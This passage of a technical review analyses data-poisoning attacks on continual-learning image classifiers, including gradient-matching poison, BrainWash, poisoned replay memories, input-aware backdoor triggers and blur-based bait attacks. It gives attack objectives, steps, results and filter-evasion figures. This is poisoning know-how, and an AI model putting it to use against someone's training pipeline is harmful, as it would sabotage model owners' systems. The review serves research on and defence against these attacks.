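Mislabelled images from an old task are easy to spot. A person checking a batch of eights and nines would notice a zero in it. Both papers therefore look for correctly labelled images of the new task that move the weights in the same direction as the flipped ones. The attacker solves

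$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\operatorname{dist}\Big(\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta;X_t+\delta,\,Y_t),\;\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta;X_s,\tilde Y_s)\Big).$$

Here $X_t$ are the new-task images that the attacker may alter, and $Y_t$ are their correct labels. The constraint keeps every pixel change within $\epsilon$. The second gradient is the one that label flipping would produce. If the two gradients matched exactly, a training step on the altered images would do the same harm as a step on mislabelled old images, even though the old images never enter the training set. Gradient alignment attacks on static classifiers work the same way, but they target a single image rather than a whole old task.

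Li and Ditzler measure the match by cosine similarity, which depends only on the directions of the gradients. Liu and Ditzler use cosine similarity for the photographic datasets and squared Euclidean distance for the MNIST variants. They optimise the images by PGD in two nested loops. The inner loop adjusts the images to improve the match at the current weights. The outer loop then trains a copy of the model on the altered images for a step and recomputes the gradients, because poison that matches only at the starting weights could stop working once the victim's weights move. (The printed algorithm adds the gradient of the distance, which would make the match worse. The sign is correct for a similarity, which is what the earlier paper had there.)

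The derivation considers one gradient step and leaves out both the regularisation penalty and replay. The attacker also does not know the parameter importances that EWC or SI has computed. The derivation therefore does not guarantee that the poison works on the real learner, so its effect has to be tested experimentally.

Liu and Ditzler define three attackers. The white-box attacker has the model's weights and the target task's data. The grey-box attacker knows only the model's architecture, and the black-box attacker does not know even the architecture. The grey-box and black-box attackers train a substitute model on other examples of the target task. The table gives final accuracy on the first task when 5% of the data in the last two tasks is poisoned.

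| Learner and data | Clean | PACOL, white-box | PACOL, black-box | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, Rotation-MNIST | 63.2% | 55.7% | 59.6% | 33.0% |
| Online EWC, Rotation-MNIST | 64.8% | 52.3% | 59.2% | 32.4% |
| SI, Rotation-MNIST | 54.5% | 42.4% | 47.0% | 21.4% |
| Generative replay, Rotation-MNIST | 93.3% | 83.4% | 87.0% | 16.5% |
| Generative replay, Split-MNIST | 87.1% | 65.7% | 63.7% | 4.3% |
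| Generative replay, Split-SVHN | 71.0% | 59.8% | 58.8% | 14.7% |

PACOL lowers accuracy substantially in most of these cases, but much less than label flipping does. With EWC, PACOL removes 7.5 points and flipping removes 30, so the gradient match is evidently only partial. Li and Ditzler's earlier results show the same pattern at higher doses. On their three-dataset sequence, correctly labelled poison at 10% lowered EWC's accuracy on the digits to 56.3%, while flipping lowered it to 4.8%. Their figures for 20% are less reliable because the rows for EWC and online EWC are identical for all three tasks, including the error margins, so at least one row is presumably a copying mistake.

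Neither paper tests random noise of the same size, so some of PACOL's effect could come from training on degraded images rather than from the gradient match. Later experiments on BrainWash suggest that this part is small at the bound of 0.1 (on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) used for the regularised learners, but those experiments used different data and networks.

#### Can filters find the poison?

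Liu and Ditzler poisoned 1% of the new task's data and tried four standard filters for unusual data. One removes the images farthest from the average of their class. A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around normal data, an isolation forest flags points that a few random splits separate from the rest, and the local outlier factor compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. The researchers applied the filters to raw pixels, a two-dimensional map of the data, or features from the model after the first task. The table shows how much of the poison the filters caught in the features when they could discard 5% of the data.

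| Filter | Digits, flipped | Digits, PACOL | CIFAR-10, flipped | CIFAR-10, PACOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from class average | 96.4% | 7.9% | 57.6% | 4.5% |
| One-class SVM | 66.0% | 18.2% | 52.9% | 57.7% |
| Isolation forest | 81.7% | 6.8% | 59.4% | 2.6% |
| Local outlier factor | 29.8% | 7.6% | 16.5% | 2.9% |

Most of the filters were nearly useless against PACOL, since discarding 5% of the data at random would remove 5% of the poison on average. The exception was the one-class SVM on CIFAR-10, which caught slightly more of PACOL's images than of the mislabelled ones. Liu and Ditzler call this surprising but don't explain it. A defender who happened to choose that filter and those features would have removed more than half of the poison.

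The CIFAR-10 columns are also weak evidence about a dangerous attack, because PACOL had only a small effect on that dataset at the same dose. The evidence that the poison can be both harmful and hard to filter comes from experiments on digits. In Li and Ditzler's plot, poisoned and clean digits lie close together, but a two-dimensional plot can hide differences that a detector could use.

### Damaging one task and sparing the rest

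*Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) assumes an attacker with more access, who has the data from every task and the current model, and knows the learning method. The attacker uses this access and knowledge to make the model lose accuracy on one chosen task while keeping it on the others.

A small network generates the noise for each new-task image. To train this network, the attacker first trains a copy of the victim on the noisy images, with the EWC or SI penalty included, and records the copy's weights along the way. From each set of recorded weights, the attacker simulates another update, measures the loss on the target task, and adjusts the noise network to increase that loss. A second term in the objective penalises changes in the model's outputs on the other old tasks. PACOL's attacker imitates a harmful gradient instead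 of simulating the victim's training.

The experiments used five-task versions of MNIST, and the attack altered the images of the last task by up to 0.2 per pixel. On permuted MNIST, where each task shuffles the pixels of every digit in its own fixed order, EWC finished with 90.3% accuracy on the first task after clean training, 86.6% after random noise and 60.1% after the attack. For SI, the figures were 91.0%, 91.5% and 51.9%. When the attack targeted the second task instead, both learners fell to about 56% on it. A network with no protection against forgetting kept 80.6% on the first task when all the data were clean, so the attack more than cancelled EWC's benefit.

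Without the term that protects the other tasks, the attack on EWC lowered accuracy on the three old tasks outside the target by an average of 7.2 points, compared with accuracy just after the model learned each task. With the term, the drop was 2.0 points, close to the 1.3 points in clean training. Accuracy on the new task stayed above 95%.

The attack was much weaker on Split-MNIST. When it targeted the second task under SI, accuracy was 77.7%, compared with 79.2% under random noise, a difference too small to mean much without repeated runs. Accuracy on other tasks also rose or fell by more than ten points. Han and colleagues attribute this to similar shapes among the digits, such as 1 and 7, which lead the model to use some of the same weights for different tasks. Precise targeting may require tasks that overlap as little as the artificial shuffles of permuted MNIST.

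### BrainWash: no old data

*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can obtain a model but not the data that trained it. The attacker has the current weights, after $T-1$ tasks, and the clean data of task $T$, but does not know which continual-learning method the victim uses or how strong its penalty is. The attacker wants the model to forget all the earlier tasks.

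The attack begins by building a stand-in for the old data, a technique called model inversion. The attacker picks a class from an old task and adjusts the pixels of artificial images until the model confidently assigns them to it. Many meaningless patterns would pass that test, so the objective includes further terms:

$$\min_{\{x^i\}}\;\sum_i \mathcal{L}(x^i,\hat y^i;\theta^*)+\sum_i R_{\text{prior}}(x^i)+\alpha\sum_l\Big(\lVert\mu_l-m_l\rVert^2+\lVert\sigma_l^2-v_l\rVert^2\Big).$$

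The first term steers each image towards the chosen class $\hat y^i$. The second discourages extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The third uses the batch-normalisation layers found in many networks, which rescale signals inside the network and store a running mean $m_l$ and variance $v_l$ of the signals that passed through layer $l$ during training. It steers the artificial images towards producing a mean $\mu_l$ and variance $\sigma_l^2$ similar to the stored values.

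The attacker then optimises the noise $\delta$ added to the new task's images:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty<\epsilon}\;\sum_{j}\mathcal{L}\big(\hat x^j,\hat y^j;\tilde\theta(\delta)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\tilde\theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta;X_T+\delta,Y_T).$$

The sum runs over the artificial images $\hat x^j$ of all old tasks. The inner problem is ordinary training on the noisy new images, starting from the stolen weights, without protection against forgetting. The attacker approximates it by simulating a single training step, then measures the old-task loss and differentiates that loss with respect to the noise, repeating this many times. Abbasi and colleagues call this attacker reckless. A cautious version also subtracts the loss on clean new-task images, so that the model still learns the new task and the owner has less reason to be suspicious.

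#### Results against clean data and random noise

The researchers attacked five regularised learners: EWC, memory aware synapses (MAS), Riemannian walk (RWALK), active forgetting of negative transfer (AFEC) and auxiliary network continual learning (ANCL). They used CIFAR-100, miniImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet in a task-incremental setting. The attacker altered every image in the last task. The table shows average forgetting, in percentage points, on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks.

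| Learner | Clean | Noise, $\epsilon=0.1$ | Reckless, $\epsilon=0.1$ | Noise, $\epsilon=0.3$ | Cautious, $\epsilon=0.3$ | Reckless, $\epsilon=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 5.2 | 5.1 | 12.6 | 12.2 | 24.7 | 29.1 |
| AFEC | 2.9 | 3.6 | 8.8 | 14.4 | 24.2 | 24.6 |
| ANCL | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 30.4 |
| MAS | 1.8 | 1.8 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 22.8 | 17.9 |
| RWALK | 6.0 | 5.1 | 14.5 | 25.5 | 32.5 | 21.6 |

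The random-noise results are the most useful part of this experiment because they help separate the effect of the attack's design from the effect of noise alone. Averaged over all five learners and all three datasets, forgetting is 3.6 points with clean data, 3.7 with random noise of up to 0.1 and 14.2 with the reckless attack at the same bound, so nearly all the extra forgetting at 0.1 comes from the attack's design. At 0.3 the averages are 13.7 points for random noise and 27.1 for the attack, so random noise alone would cause more than two-fifths of the extra forgetting. For RWALK on CIFAR-100, random noise does more damage than the reckless attack. A bound of 0.3 is also very loose, almost ten times the limit of 8/255 in the static benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues.

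Individual entries should be read with some caution because the results have no error margins. On miniImageNet, mild random noise appears to raise EWC's accuracy on the last task from 56.8% to 64.2%, which is probably chance variation. Abbasi and colleagues conclude from the miniImageNet results that ANCL and RWALK best withstood the attack, but on CIFAR-100, ANCL forgot more than any other learner under the reckless attack at 0.3.

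The cautious attack can also be detected because it lowers accuracy on the last task. At the smaller bound, that accuracy averages 47.4% across learners and datasets, compared with 62.1% after clean training. An owner with a trustworthy validation set and some idea of what accuracy to expect would notice this drop of about 15 points, but one who checked only accuracy on the poisoned training images might not.

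Attacks designed for static classifiers also cause considerable forgetting. Against EWC on CIFAR-100, *MetaPoison* caused 22.9 points of forgetting and two other attacks caused 21.4 and 19.4, compared with 29.1 for BrainWash. *MetaPoison* also left the last task more accurate than BrainWash did, at 35.3% compared with 25.5%. Optimising for forgetting increases it, but anything that makes the new data sufficiently unusual for the network seems to cause some forgetting.

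BrainWash was only slightly less effective later in the sequence. With CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, poisoning the tenth caused 17.5 points of forgetting and poisoning the twentieth caused 14.0, compared with about two in the clean runs. Abbasi and colleagues also tested the attack on two class-incremental learners that replay 1,000 stored images, where it added roughly four and seven points of forgetting to the clean figures.

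*Attacks on Continual Semantic Segmentation by Perturbing Incremental Samples* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to models that assign a class to every pixel of an image. The attack reportedly harmed performance on both old and new classes, even though the attacker did not know the learning method.

### Why the regularisation penalty does not stop these attacks

Poison in a new task gets past EWC and related methods because their penalty cannot distinguish poisoned data from ordinary training data. The penalty does slow the attack, and Li and Ditzler describe it as a natural defence.

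At the start of a new task the weights are at their old values $\theta^*$, where EWC's penalty and its gradient are both zero. The first step therefore follows the new data alone, poison included. The penalty only pushes back as the weights move away. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the loss on the new data has a constant gradient $g$. Weight $i$ then comes to rest at a distance

$$d_i=-\frac{g_i}{\lambda F_i}$$

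from its old value. If $g$ is the sum of a clean part and a poisoned part, $\lambda F_i$ divides both. A larger $\lambda$ holds back the poison, and it holds back the new task by the same factor.

Abbasi and colleagues tested this by training EWC with a range of penalty strengths $\lambda$ on the first nine tasks of CIFAR-100 and poisoning the tenth. The attack increased forgetting at every strength. Very large values of $\lambda$ reduced its effect slightly, but they also kept the model from learning the first nine tasks well, so raising $\lambda$ as a defence leads to much lower accuracy on those tasks even without an attack.

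The importances $F_i$ are also imperfect, because they treat each weight separately and describe the old loss only near $\theta^*$. Many small changes to weights that look unimportant individually may do serious harm together. Han and colleagues' attacker can search for such changes because its simulated training includes the penalty. The other attackers' poison still works even though they ignore the penalty when designing it.

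Some penalties seem to reduce the poison's effect more than others. On rotated MNIST with correctly labelled poison at 20%, Li and Ditzler found that EWC lost 6 points on the first task, online EWC 10 and SI 14. They suggest that EWC does better because it keeps separate importances for each old task. It is harder to say how much protection any of the penalties gives, because none of these studies ran the same attack on a learner without one.

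### What access to the model contributes

Liu and Ditzler write that their white-box attacks reduced accuracy the most, but their tables only partly support this. Outside Split-CIFAR-10, the white-box attacker did the most damage in nine of the 18 combinations of learner, dataset and dose. On Split-MNIST and Split-SVHN, the grey-box or black-box attacker always did more, though the differences are often within the error margins. A substitute model trained on data from the old task was nearly as useful to the attacker as the real one.

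For BrainWash the weights matter much more, because they are the attacker's only source of information about the old tasks. Against EWC on CIFAR-100, the attack caused 28.8 points of forgetting with artificial images made from the weights and 28.2 with real images from the old tasks. It still caused 23.6 points without the terms that make the artificial images realistic. Deleting old data therefore gives little protection against an attacker who holds the model.

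So the attacker needs either old data or the model, not both. Timing is difficult in the white-box case, however, because the attacker has to obtain the weights after one update and alter the next task's data before the owner trains on that data. Liu and Ditzler concede that such access is hard to get in practice.

In later work, Pawlak and colleagues gave their attacker only one task's data, with no access to the model or to other tasks, and still reported severe losses in class-incremental learners that store no examples. Their attacks do general damage rather than erasing one chosen old task and sparing the others. The best evidence for such targeted erasure is still Han and colleagues' result on permuted MNIST, where the attacker had the model and every task's data.

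## Poisoning the memory that a learner replays

Replay is the usual remedy for forgetting. The learner trains on old examples again during every later task. The survey *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) calls this direct replay when the examples are stored images and generative replay when a generator imitates them. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) found that storing more examples sharply reduces forgetting.

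Once the original data are gone, the learner has nothing to check its memory against, so poison in the memory keeps doing damage in later tasks without further work by the attacker. *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (2021) made an early version of this argument. An attack on EWC had used mislabelled images with visible patterns, and the paper extended it to other regularised learners and to generative replay.

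### Two poisoned exemplars out of twenty

A learner that stores 2,000 images from the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 has 20 exemplars per class. Suppose an attacker alters two of the 500 training images in one class, or 0.4%. If both become exemplars, they make up 10% of the data for that class in all later training.

When the learner picks its exemplars at random, it has about a 0.15% chance of picking both altered images and about an 8% chance of picking at least one. On average, the poisoned share of the memory is still 0.4%. To get two poisoned exemplars on average, the attacker would have to alter 50 of the 500 images. To reach 10% with only two altered images, the attacker must be able to write to the memory directly or predict which images the learner will keep. Predicting the choice is possible in principle because some learners follow a fixed rule. iCaRL, for example, chooses exemplars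 whose average feature vector is close to that of the whole class.

In *On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, Bonicelli, Boschini and colleagues (2022) measured how wrong labels in the memory affect accuracy. They used DER++ (dark experience replay, unrelated to the DER that adds feature extractors) with a memory of 500 CIFAR-100 images. As each image entered the memory, they gave it a random new label with a set probability. Final accuracy was 37.1% with no wrong labels, 36.1% with 1%, 31.4% with 10% and 28.7% with 25%. (The paper prints these shares as 0.01%, 0.1% and 0.25%, but 0.1% of 500 images is half an image, so they are presumably fractions with a stray percent sign.) These errors were random, so an attacker who chose which labels to change could presumably do more damage.

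The learner trains on its few exemplars so often that it tends to memorise them. Bonicelli and colleagues could partly guess from a trained model which images were in its memory, and this was easier when the memory was small. They added a penalty that stops the network's output from changing sharply with small changes to a stored image. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the penalty reduced the accuracy loss from 5.8 points to 3.7, but when 25% were wrong, the learner lost about 8.4 points with or without it.

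### A trigger that the generator fails to copy

Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, attack learners that store no old images. For each task, the learner trains a separate generator, which takes a label and produces an image to match. The attack works in five steps:

1. While a task is current, the attacker adds a faint trigger to a quarter of its images and gives those images wrong labels.
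2. The classifier learns to give the wrong label when the trigger is present and the right one otherwise. The owner's test images have no trigger, so accuracy on the task looks normal.
3. The generator trains on the same data. It picks up the wrong pairings of image and label but fails to reproduce the trigger.
4. The owner discards the data and moves on to the next task.
5. The generator now supplies imitations of the old task. Some have wrong labels but no trigger to set them apart, so the classifier applies the wrong labels to ordinary images and its accuracy on the old task falls.

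The attacker uses a backdoor technique but doesn't need to alter any test images. Unlike the attacks in the previous section, this one harms performance on a task by poisoning that task's own data, and the damage appears only after the owner has discarded the data.

#### Designing the trigger

If the generator copied the trigger, the attack would fail, because the classifier would go on treating the mislabelled images as a special case. Kang, Shi and Zhang found that generators easily reproduce a fixed white square, and even shapes with random colours and positions. They therefore use an input-aware backdoor, a method that Nguyen and Tran published in 2020. For each wrong label $y'$, a small network $B_{y'}$ computes a different trigger for every image. The attacker trains these networks together with a substitute classifier, and adds a penalty to the classification loss:

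$$L_{\text{div}}=\sum\frac{\lVert x-\hat x\rVert}{\lVert B_{y'}(x)-B_{y'}(\hat x)\rVert}.$$

The penalty is large when two different images, $x$ and $\hat x$, get similar triggers. The attacker also gives another 15% of the images a trigger computed for a different image and leaves their labels correct. This trains the classifier to respond to a trigger only on the image it was computed for.

To test whether generators lose input-aware triggers, the researchers trained detectors that recognised triggered images with 97% accuracy. When 90% of a generator's training images had input-aware triggers, only 40% of its output did. With the white square, the two shares were almost equal. When the researchers trained new classifiers on replayed images, the white square still fooled them every time, but the input-aware triggers never did. This is good evidence that input-aware triggers disappear, although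 it is experimental and comes from one dataset and one type of generator.

#### The attacker's access

The attacker can change the current task's images and labels but cannot see the victim's weights, its generators or the images it replays, so the attacker trains a substitute classifier and substitute generators, usually with architectures close to the victim's. Pawlak and colleagues classify this as access to a single task, which is true at any one moment, but the published algorithm runs during every task and carries the substitute models forward, so the attacker needs access to each task in turn. The poisoning budget is also large. In the main experiments, the attacker alters 40% of each task, counting the correctly labelled images with borrowed triggers, and each trigger may change 5% of an image's pixels.

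#### Results

On Split-MNIST, accuracy on past tasks was 0% without replay, stayed high with clean replay and fell to around 25% under attack. Accuracy on each current task stayed close to 100%. On Split-CIFAR-10, the attack removed the entire benefit of replay, reducing accuracy on past tasks to 0%. When the learner trained on clothing images and then on digits, its final accuracy on clothing was 14% without replay, 66% with clean replay and 17% under attack.

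The effect depends on what share of the images is poisoned, though not consistently. On Split-MNIST, accuracy on past tasks was about 30% when 15% of the images had both triggers and wrong labels, and above 70% when 5% did. But with the same 5% share, an attacker whose substitute classifier had a different architecture from the victim's reduced accuracy from 90% to 35%. It would be surprising if knowing less about the victim made the attack stronger. Differences between runs may explain part of the discrepancy, but the paper gives no error margins for these results.

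Wrong labels alone do not easily explain such large losses. After the fifth task, the labels of 24% of the replayed images differed from the predictions of a classifier trained on clean digits. Of the images it classified as zeros, about 95% were labelled 0, and for every digit the correct label was the most common by a wide margin. A learner that gave each digit its most common label would still get most digits right. Kang, Shi and Zhang point out that the poison also distorts the replayed images, which may account for some of the damage. The learner they attacked also seems unusually sensitive to wrong labels. When they flipped 25% of the labels without adding triggers, its accuracy on the current task fell below 20% from the second task onwards. In Bonicelli and colleagues' test, the same share of wrong labels in the memory lowered accuracy by about eight points.

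#### Filtering the replayed images

The researchers tried filtering the replayed images with a one-class SVM set to discard 15%, 25% or 35% of them. The filter helped slightly on Split-MNIST, but accuracy on past tasks still fell below 50% there and to almost zero on Split-CIFAR-10. They did not test neural cleansing, a method that searches a trained classifier for a universal trigger, because Nguyen and Tran had shown that input-aware triggers evade it.

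An easier check is to look at the new data before training. The triggers are inconspicuous, but a quarter of the images are plainly mislabeled, and a person who looked at 20 of them would almost certainly notice. The attack is therefore most plausible where nobody checks the labels.

### Poisoned exemplars from substitute models

Perla, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Are Exemplar-Based Class Incremental Learning Models Victim of Black-Box Poison Attacks?*, target learners that store real images. Their attacker sees only the class labels that the victim model outputs, cannot query the model interactively, and uses images that do not overlap with the victim's training or test data.

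The attacker instead trains a substitute model, or surrogate, on ImageNet classes related to those in CIFAR-100, which the victim learns in ten tasks of ten classes. The attacker then perturbs images until the surrogate misclassifies them, and relies on the perturbations also working against the victim. Perla and colleagues tried four surrogate architectures (ResNet18, VGG19, DenseNet121 and EfficientNet) and five ways of making the perturbations. Three are variants of FGSM designed to transfer between models, for example by averaging gradients over several steps. The other two disrupt features inside the surrogate.

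They attacked six learners:

- Replay simply mixes exemplars into the new data.
- iCaRL classifies an image by its nearest prototype, which it computes from the exemplars.
- WA rescales the output weights of new classes so that they do not dominate the old ones.
- DER adds a feature extractor for each task.
- MEMO shares the early layers between tasks and adds only later ones.
- FOSTER adds an extractor for the new task and then compresses the enlarged network back to its former size.

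The table gives the average and range of what the paper calls forgetting, in percentage points, over the 20 combinations of surrogate and perturbation method.

| Learner | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 9.0 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| DER | 7.7 | 4.9 | 11.7 |
| MEMO | 7.0 | 3.4 | 9.3 |
| iCaRL | 2.7 | 0.5 | 6.8 |
| FOSTER | 0.8 | −1.2 | 3.6 |
| WA | −3.0 | −5.3 | 0.0 |

Perla and colleagues define forgetting as the difference between each task's initial and final accuracy. But they probably report the difference between the clean and attacked models, rather than the ordinary loss over a sequence of tasks, which tends to be much larger. In *Amnesia*, Sharshar, Kumar and Guizani (2026) measured 57 points of forgetting for a simple replay learner on ten-task CIFAR-100 without any attack.

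On that reading, the attack did moderate damage to Replay, DER and MEMO, and almost none to FOSTER. WA's accuracy was slightly higher under attack in 19 of the 20 combinations. The poison may have helped by adding variety to the training data. Alternatively, if all 20 comparisons used the same clean run, the pattern could appear because that run scored poorly by chance. Perla and colleagues report that WA, FOSTER and iCaRL resisted the attack in early tasks and lost accuracy in later ones, so some late damage may not show in the averages.

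iCaRL, WA and FOSTER, the three learners that resisted best, all train the new model partly to match the outputs of an earlier one (distillation), so the exemplars' labels are not their only source of information about old classes. This could explain why they resisted better, but the experiment does not test it.

The paper also reports a transfer rate, the share of perturbed images that the victim misclassifies. The rate is about 22% to 25% for WA and mostly between 45% and 60% for the others. It overstates the attack's success because it includes images that the victim would have misclassified anyway. A high transfer rate also doesn't mean that training on the images does much damage. FOSTER misclassified about half of the perturbed images but lost less than one point on average.

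Perla and colleagues conclude that images from outside the victim's dataset make better poison than images from CIFAR-100, but the difference is small. With surrogates trained on CIFAR-100, the average loss was 7.8 points for Replay, 5.7 for MEMO and 7.9 for DER, slightly more than DER lost to the outside images. It is more useful for an attacker to know that access to the victim's data seems to make little difference.

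### How well a clean memory protects

A memory that contains only clean examples should help against poison that arrives in a later task. Replay responds to harm more directly than EWC's penalty does. When poison makes the model worse at an old class, the loss on that class's exemplars rises, and the next training step adjusts the weights to reduce it.

The BrainWash experiments in the previous section give this some support, since the attack added much less forgetting in the two replay learners than in the worst-hit regularised learners. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups were tested in different continual-learning settings. Abbasi and colleagues emphasise that the attack also significantly harms replay learners.

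Sharshar and colleagues found that a clean memory gave much less protection. They tested a replay learner with 500 stored images on CIFAR-10, where it reached 50.4% accuracy without an attack. Accuracy fell to 25.5% under BrainWash, 19.6% under Li and Ditzler's attack and 15.8% under PACOL. They describe the setting as task-incremental, but guessing between two classes per task would give 50%. The figures make more sense for class-incremental learning, though the loss is severe in either setting.

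One likely reason replay does little to correct the damage is that the learner memorises its stored images. Bonicelli and colleagues found that as later tasks arrive, a replay learner still classifies those images correctly, but its decisions become less reliable around other images of the same classes. The loss on the stored images can then stay low while accuracy on the old task falls. Generative replay has a further weakness because its examples are only imitations. In the *PACOL* experiments, mislabelled images did severe damage to a learner of this kind.

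A clean memory helps only if the learner replays it properly. An attack by Sharshar and colleagues changes only which stored examples the learner replays, not their images or labels, yet it reduced a replay learner's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 35.2% to 20.3%.

A larger memory should help against both kinds of poisoning because it represents the old classes better and dilutes a few bad exemplars. If the learner in the earlier example kept all 500 images of the class, the two altered ones would again be only 0.4% of what it replays. But *Forget Forgetting* also found that a very large memory slows the learning of new tasks, and many owners cannot keep that much old data.

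## Poisoning a single task without access to the model

Most attackers in the last two sections needed old data, the model's weights or access to several tasks. Pawlak and colleagues give their attacker only the data of one task. In their scenario, a model owner gets training data from several suppliers, one of whom is malicious. That supplier doesn't know when the owner will train on the images, so it can't use white-box attacks.

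The attacker can still spoil the images. Pawlak and colleagues use CIFAR-C, a standard collection of image corruptions such as blur, noise and reduced contrast, which researchers normally apply to test images to see how well a trained classifier copes. The attacker optimises nothing and leaves every label correct. There are two main attacks:

- The uniform attack applies one corruption to every image in the task.
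- The bait attack applies it to every image in half of the task's classes and leaves the other half clean. The network can then learn to recognise the corruption instead of the objects.

The main experiments use Gaussian blur. Some loss of accuracy on the poisoned task is expected, so the results that matter are those for the other tasks, whose data are clean.

### The same poison in joint training

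Pawlak and colleagues also trained a static classifier on the same poisoned data, which most studies of continual learners don't do. They split CIFAR-10 into five tasks of two classes each and poisoned the third task. The table gives final accuracy on clean test images, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Attack | Poisoned task | Earlier tasks | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
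| Joint | None | 93.6% | 93.4% | 92.4% | 93.1% |
| Joint | Uniform | 0.1% | 94.1% | 93.1% | 74.9% |
| Joint | Bait | 46.2% | 93.8% | 92.7% | 83.8% |
| LwF | None | 50.2% | 62.3% | 63.9% | 60.5% |
| LwF | Uniform | 39.9% | 59.1% | 65.4% | 57.8% |
| LwF | Bait | 41.9% | 43.8% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

In joint training, the bait attack did not harm the eight classes outside the poisoned task. With LwF, the same 5,000 blurred images lowered performance by 18.5 points on the earlier tasks and 13.7 points on the later ones. This is good evidence that the harm to other tasks comes from learning in sequence, since the data and the poison were the same in both cases.

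Pawlak and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that sequential learning spreads the damage from poisoning to other tasks. Their conclusion that poisoning has more severe consequences in continual learning than in joint training is too broad. The uniform attack lowered the static classifier's overall accuracy by 18.2 points and LwF's by only 2.7.

The static classifier collapses on the poisoned task because it learns to identify that task's two classes by their blur. No other class in the joint training set has blurred images. The test images are sharp, so the classifier assigns them to other classes. When a learner trains on the third task alone, blur appears in both classes, so the learner can't use it to tell them apart and has to learn how the objects differ.

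### Why blurring one class harms the others

Suppose a task contains deer and dogs, and the attacker blurs every deer image. A network can then separate the two classes by sharpness alone. It will misclassify sharp deer as dogs at test time, as a static classifier might. But the images in all the other tasks are sharp too, so a network that has learned to label sharp images as dogs may also call a ship or a truck a dog. Joint training prevents this second error because eight other classes are also sharp, so the network has to learn what a dog looks like to tell them apart.

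Lesort (2022), in *Continual Feature Selection*, calls such a cue a local spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label within one task but not across all the data. An ordinary spurious feature predicts the label throughout the training data and fails only on the test data. Blur as a sign of deer is an ordinary spurious feature in the example, so joint training doesn't remove it. Sharpness as a sign of dogs is local and misleads the learner only because the tasks arrive one at a time.

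The errors in Pawlak and colleagues' experiment fit this account. After a bait attack on CIFAR-10, the model almost never predicted the blurred class, and predicted the clean class from the same task far too often. They also considered whether the network had collapsed, giving nearly the same features for every image, but a two-dimensional map of its outputs still showed distinct groups, with some boundaries shifted.

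LwF probably has an additional weakness, because it uses the new task's images in place of the old ones (*Learning without Forgetting*, 2016). If the new images are blurred, the penalty preserves the old network's behaviour on blurred images, which may not reflect its behaviour on sharp ones. The poison would then weaken the protection against forgetting as well as disrupting learning of the new task. Pawlak and colleagues don't test this, but it would explain why the uniform attack, which adds no misleading cue within the task, also lowered LwF's accuracy on earlier tasks, from about 31% to 17% on CIFAR-100.

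Poisoning one task harms later tasks only if what the model learned from the poisoned task survives further training. Pawlak and colleagues suggest that the bait impairs later learning, but do not show how. Regularisation may help preserve what the model learned because, as Lesort points out, EWC's penalty protects weights that detect a spurious feature.

Research without an attacker also provides evidence that such cues spread between tasks. In *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Lee, Jung and Moon (2024) split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks. In a biased task, they turned most images grey in half of the classes and left most in colour in the other half. To measure how much a model relied on colour, they switched correctly classified test images between colour and grey and counted how often the model's prediction changed.

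When the first task was biased, the model usually relied more on colour in the tenth task, even though the eight tasks in between were unbiased. A biased tenth task had the same effect on the first. The reliance also built up when several tasks had the same bias, so a supplier who contributed to more than one task might do more harm than Pawlak and colleagues measured. Accuracy stayed roughly the same in these experiments, so they support the claim that a cue spreads between tasks but not the size of the losses under LwF. However, Capitani, Bonicelli and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning* that biased training data can significantly impair continual learners by leading them to rely on shortcuts.

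### Larger datasets and other learners

The advantage of the bait attack over the uniform attack depends on the dataset. The table shows the change in LwF's final accuracy, in percentage points, relative to clean training.

| Dataset | Classes in poisoned task | Attack | Earlier tasks | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Uniform | −3.2 | +1.5 | −2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Bait | −18.5 | −13.7 | −14.5 |
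| CIFAR-100 | 10 | Uniform | −13.3 | −1.1 | −9.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | Bait | −7.1 | −7.4 | −8.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 | Uniform | −10.5 | −7.3 | −11.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 | Bait | −5.5 | −3.9 | −6.2 |

Pawlak and colleagues describe the bait attack as stronger than the uniform attack, even though it corrupts half as many images. This is clearly true on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 the bait attack does more harm to later tasks. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, the uniform attack does more harm everywhere. One plausible reason is that sharpness fully separates the classes in a two-class task, but in a twenty-class task it only separates one group of ten from another, so the network must still learn real differences within each group.

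The results for EWC are weaker and more mixed. On CIFAR-10, the bait attack lowered final accuracy on earlier tasks from 11.6% to 3.7%, while accuracy on later tasks rose from 24.0% to 24.9%. The uniform attack appeared to help, raising accuracy to 15.0% on earlier tasks and 29.5% on later ones. EWC is close to chance on this sequence even with clean data, so these changes are weak evidence of either attack's effect.

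CIFAR-100 is a better test, since EWC averages 33.9% there without an attack. By the end of the sequence, no attack had changed its accuracy on earlier or later tasks by more than two points. Only accuracy on the poisoned task clearly fell, by between 10 and 23 points. Immediately after that task, two versions of the attack had lowered accuracy on earlier tasks by 7.7 and 12.6 points, but the clean model later lost about as much accuracy on them.

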